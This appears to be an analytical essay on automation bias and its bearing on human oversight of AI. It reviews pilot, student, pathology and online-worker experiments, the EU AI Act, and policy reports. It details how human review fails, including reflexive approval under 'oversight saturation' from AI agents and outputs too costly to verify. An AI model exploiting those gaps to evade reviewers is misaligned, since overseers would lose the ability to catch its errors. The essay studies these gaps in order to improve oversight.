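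Skitka's student data lend some support to the objection, because relying on the aid was not a foolish strategy for students who also had to track a moving target. A student who followed every message and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 of the 100 events right, which is better than the unaided students' average of 83.68 and almost the same as the aided students' 88.67.

Checking less was still not the best choice. The unaided students noticed nearly all of the events on which the aid failed, so the evidence was not hard to find. The aided students also seem to have gained little from any attention they saved by checking less. They did not track the target significantly better than the unaided students, and they found the experiment just as difficult.

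The objection also fits omission errors better than commission errors. A person waiting for a silent failure doesn't know when to look, but a pilot who gets a fire warning knows exactly when to look and at which engine. It also can't excuse the Berlin students who made the effort to open every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias because they see two different moral failings. Weak bias can be negligence, because the person should have checked. In strong bias, people who have seen the contrary evidence still defer to the automation, giving up a judgment they had a duty to make themselves.

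Of the 11 students who made the error in the second Berlin experiment, six did not finish checking, which fits the weak form, and one knew of the contradiction, which fits the strong form. The other four looked at the readings without taking them in, and they fit neither form very well. They consulted the evidence, so they were not negligent in the ordinary way, but they can't have knowingly deferred to the computer over evidence they had not absorbed.

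Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual abilities justify, however confident the person feels. They are answering the possible objection that strong bias is not a bias, because following a system that has usually been right may be rational for people with little confidence in their own judgment. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system was trained on data with too few such people, but accepts its high-risk label anyway because the system has generally worked well.

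The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Many people who use decision aids have no such reason. Jovchevski and colleagues count it as strong bias when pathologists change a correct estimate to match an AI system's wrong one, but the pathologists may know only that they and the system disagree. Whether they should defer depends on which of them is usually right when they disagree, and one wrong answer isn't enough to tell.

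## How the study is used in arguments about human oversight of AI

Many laws and company policies try to make AI systems safe by having a person check their output or approve their actions, which people call keeping a "human in the loop". Critics use research on automation bias to argue that this is not enough:

1. A rule relies on a person to catch an AI system's errors.
2. People whose automated aid is usually right check it less, so they miss many of its errors.
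3. Therefore, the person's presence does not by itself make the system safe.

The professional pilots in the 1998 experiment missed about 55% of the failures that triggered no warning, and all of them shut down a healthy engine after a false warning. These results support the second step of the argument. How far they apply to AI oversight depends on how closely a reviewer's job resembles a pilot's.

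The conclusion is also weaker than "human review is useless". Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but spoils a share *s* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

A reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct outputs would reduce the error rate from 10% to 5.9%. If the system's error rate were only 2%, the same reviewer would reduce it to 1.98%, which is too small an improvement to justify the reviewer's salary.

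A more reliable system can be safer overall even if it makes reviewers less careful. If the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of errors that reviewers correct falls from 80% to 40%, uncorrected errors fall from 2% of cases to 0.6%. The argument therefore matters most for systems that would be too dangerous to use without review.

### Laws and policy reports

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias but cites no experiments.

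Awareness of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. In Skitka's research, students who had been trained about such errors still followed 43% of the false directives. The EU AI Act requires more than awareness for systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match. Pairs of students in Skitka's research made about as many errors as students working alone, but the pairs shared the monitoring, so the result doesn't show that separate checks would fail.

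The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have criticized the Act for concentrating on awareness and neglecting the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also conclude that the Act doesn't deal with the problem adequately. In 2022, after reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued more broadly that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms.

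*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors. One of its cases is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which misidentified two coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Three people died. In some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system was in a mode that required a person to decide whether to fire, and that person confirmed the wrong identification.

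The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats automation bias as a threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. It also describes a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumors without AI after a few months of using it. If reviewers lose skill in this way, telling them to check more carefully won't be enough.

Recent papers apply the argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can review. Reviewers then stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and approve requests by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which they are most needed. The pilots in the 1998 study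 faced only four planted failures on one flight, so their errors are poor evidence of how someone would behave when approving hundreds of actions a day.

### How citations blur the evidence

The Georgetown report cites the 1998 paper in a passage on Tesla's driver-assistance software. The citation is attached to a sentence with two claims: that even experienced users can rely too much on a badly designed system, and that software often gets the blame when automated cars have accidents. The experiment with airline pilots is relevant to the first claim, but it did not study who gets the blame.

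Bengio and colleagues write that people in settings "such as aviation or task monitoring" act on automation's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. They cite a review of the medical literature and the 2000 accountability study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, whose 181 participants were not pilots. Their claim is true of both settings, but the 1998 paper would have been better evidence for aviation.

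The studies' titles can mislead readers about who took part. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, cites a different article, from 2000, whose title includes the question of whether "crews" are better than individuals. The crews were pairs of students, but a reader could easily picture two airline pilots because the article appeared in an aviation psychology journal.

Some papers make smaller mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) credit the concept of automation bias to "Mosier and Skitka (2018)", although the chapter dates from 1996. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, presents a remark by Skitka's group as a response to airline crashes, but the group's evidence came from experiments.

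Merging the pilot and student experiments makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only the students were compared with a group that had no automated aid, so readers may wrongly believe that a controlled comparison showed how many errors automation causes among airline pilots.

### Experiments with modern AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers did a dull office task. They saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether each figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could control the errors.

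Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Accepting all seven would have given a score of 43%, while participants averaged about 67%, so their review helped a great deal. But an aid that is wrong more than half the time is very different from a cockpit computer, and the experiment can't show what happens when people get used to an aid that is nearly always right.

Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure from the AI, and this extra work made them more reluctant to disagree with it. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants did, as Bengio and colleagues report, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, which the safety report leaves out. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

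Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants nor seeing three wrong figures at the start made a difference. An early failure had made the Berlin students more careful, but the online workers had to notice the early errors for themselves, which may explain why the results differed. People with favorable attitudes to AI caught fewer errors, but Beck and colleagues could only measure these attitudes, not assign them, so something else about those people may be responsible.

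Online workers also have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The 1998 pilots are an exception, so expertise and realistic tasks don't guarantee protection against it.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 experts trained in pathology on a realistic task. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the 560 aided judgments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

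The 560 judgments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where wrong advice could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. But experts might change some of their estimates after two weeks even without an AI, and the experiment apparently had no group that repeated the task alone.

Medical researchers have also tested language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in which physicians with AI training still showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports another study, in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they became more confident even when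 they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review worked.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also err through algorithm aversion, discounting or rejecting correct automated advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared this error with automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

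In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice at much higher rates, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a reviewer is more likely to reject an AI system's correct advice than to follow its wrong advice.

The rates for wrong advice understate how often people give in to it, because the trials include some in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, they used a statistical model to estimate rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

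The rates for rejecting correct advice are probably much too high. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 520 easier rounds would have included advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Advice counted as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and then received matching advice would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

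This would explain an otherwise strange result. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, the cadets "rejected" its correct advice in 229 of roughly 258 trials, though they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias.

The difference in how cadets and the public responded to wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The public got only 52% right during practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also had military training, knew more about AI and were surveyed in 2025 rather than 2022.

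The human analyst provides a comparison that the 1998 experiment lacked. Members of the public changed their answers 12.1% of the time after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from a person. For cadets, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so much of what looks like automation bias in this task may be a general willingness to take advice.

The error that led the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people, is also hard to classify. According to the Georgetown report, the ship's computer correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew rejected the computer's output. If the crew instead misread it under stress, the error is more like the pilots' phantom memories than distrust of a machine.

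### When checking is as hard as the task

A pilot who doubted the fire warning could quickly check five other indicators, but someone reviewing an AI system's work may have no comparable way to check it. If the system summarizes a 300-page file, the reviewer has to read the file to be sure the summary leaves out nothing important. The system's explanation of its answer isn't an independent check, because whatever caused a wrong answer may also have affected the explanation.

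When checking an AI's work takes nearly as long as doing the task, careful checking uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An employer must then either give up most of that saving or accept that reviewers will check only some of the work.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, typically found the bias in diagnoses where the automation's answer was hard to verify. Few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistically significant difference from a control group, so the link between the bias and difficulty of verification is only suggestive. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that more complex tasks did not increase errors from automation bias, but a complex prescription may still be easy to check if a reliable reference is available.

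The annotation experiment shows more directly how much error detection depends on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, although every screen showed a summary of the rules. For one company, the AI's figure was correct but recognizing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants got it right.

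These failures may not be automation bias, because nobody in the experiment did the task without suggestions, and people who don't understand the rules might do just as badly alone. That would still be a problem for a policy that depends on human review. A reviewer of AI may be unable to tell whether an answer is right even after checking it conscientiously, whereas the usual argument is that reviewers stop checking.

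### Can better oversight answer the argument?

Supporters of human oversight can reply that these studies show what happens when organizations manage oversight badly. The Georgetown report recommends qualification standards for users, consistent interface design and regular reviews of the policies for using a system. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies, favor designs that make people verify the AI's answer. They found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust.

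The annotation experiment suggests that people will disagree with an AI less often if only disagreement requires extra work. A form could ask reviewers for a reason whether they accept or reject the AI's answer. This would at least not reward acceptance, though it would slow every decision.

In *Check the box!* (2023), Cordula Kupfer and colleagues tested two other remedies in personnel selection. In the first task, participants who had learned that the system made errors clicked on detailed information an average of 22 times, compared with about 15 for those made responsible for the decision and 12 for the control group. Individuals varied widely and the groups had only about 30 people each, but the pattern resembles earlier results, in which specific warnings about errors helped Skitka's students and assigned accountability had no significant effect on the 1998 pilots.

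People can click more without catching more errors, as shown by the Berlin students who looked at information without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those focused on verification, had produced "little success". It also found that correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the aid would be a bad solution.

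A remedy can also reduce one kind of error and increase another. In selective prediction, an AI system gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias among clinicians, but led them to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, as pilots do in an omission error.

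This mixed record is a good reason not to make the reviewer the only safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe the alternative of combining several independent layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. Automation bias weakens this independence. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer who always checks misses 20% of its errors. Together they let through errors in 1% of cases. If the reviewer accepts half of the answers without checking, that rises to 3%, although the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

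An organization can measure how independent its reviewers are by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also treats the quality of oversight as measurable, and proposes automated checks for properties that don't require human judgment. Green would have government agencies show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.
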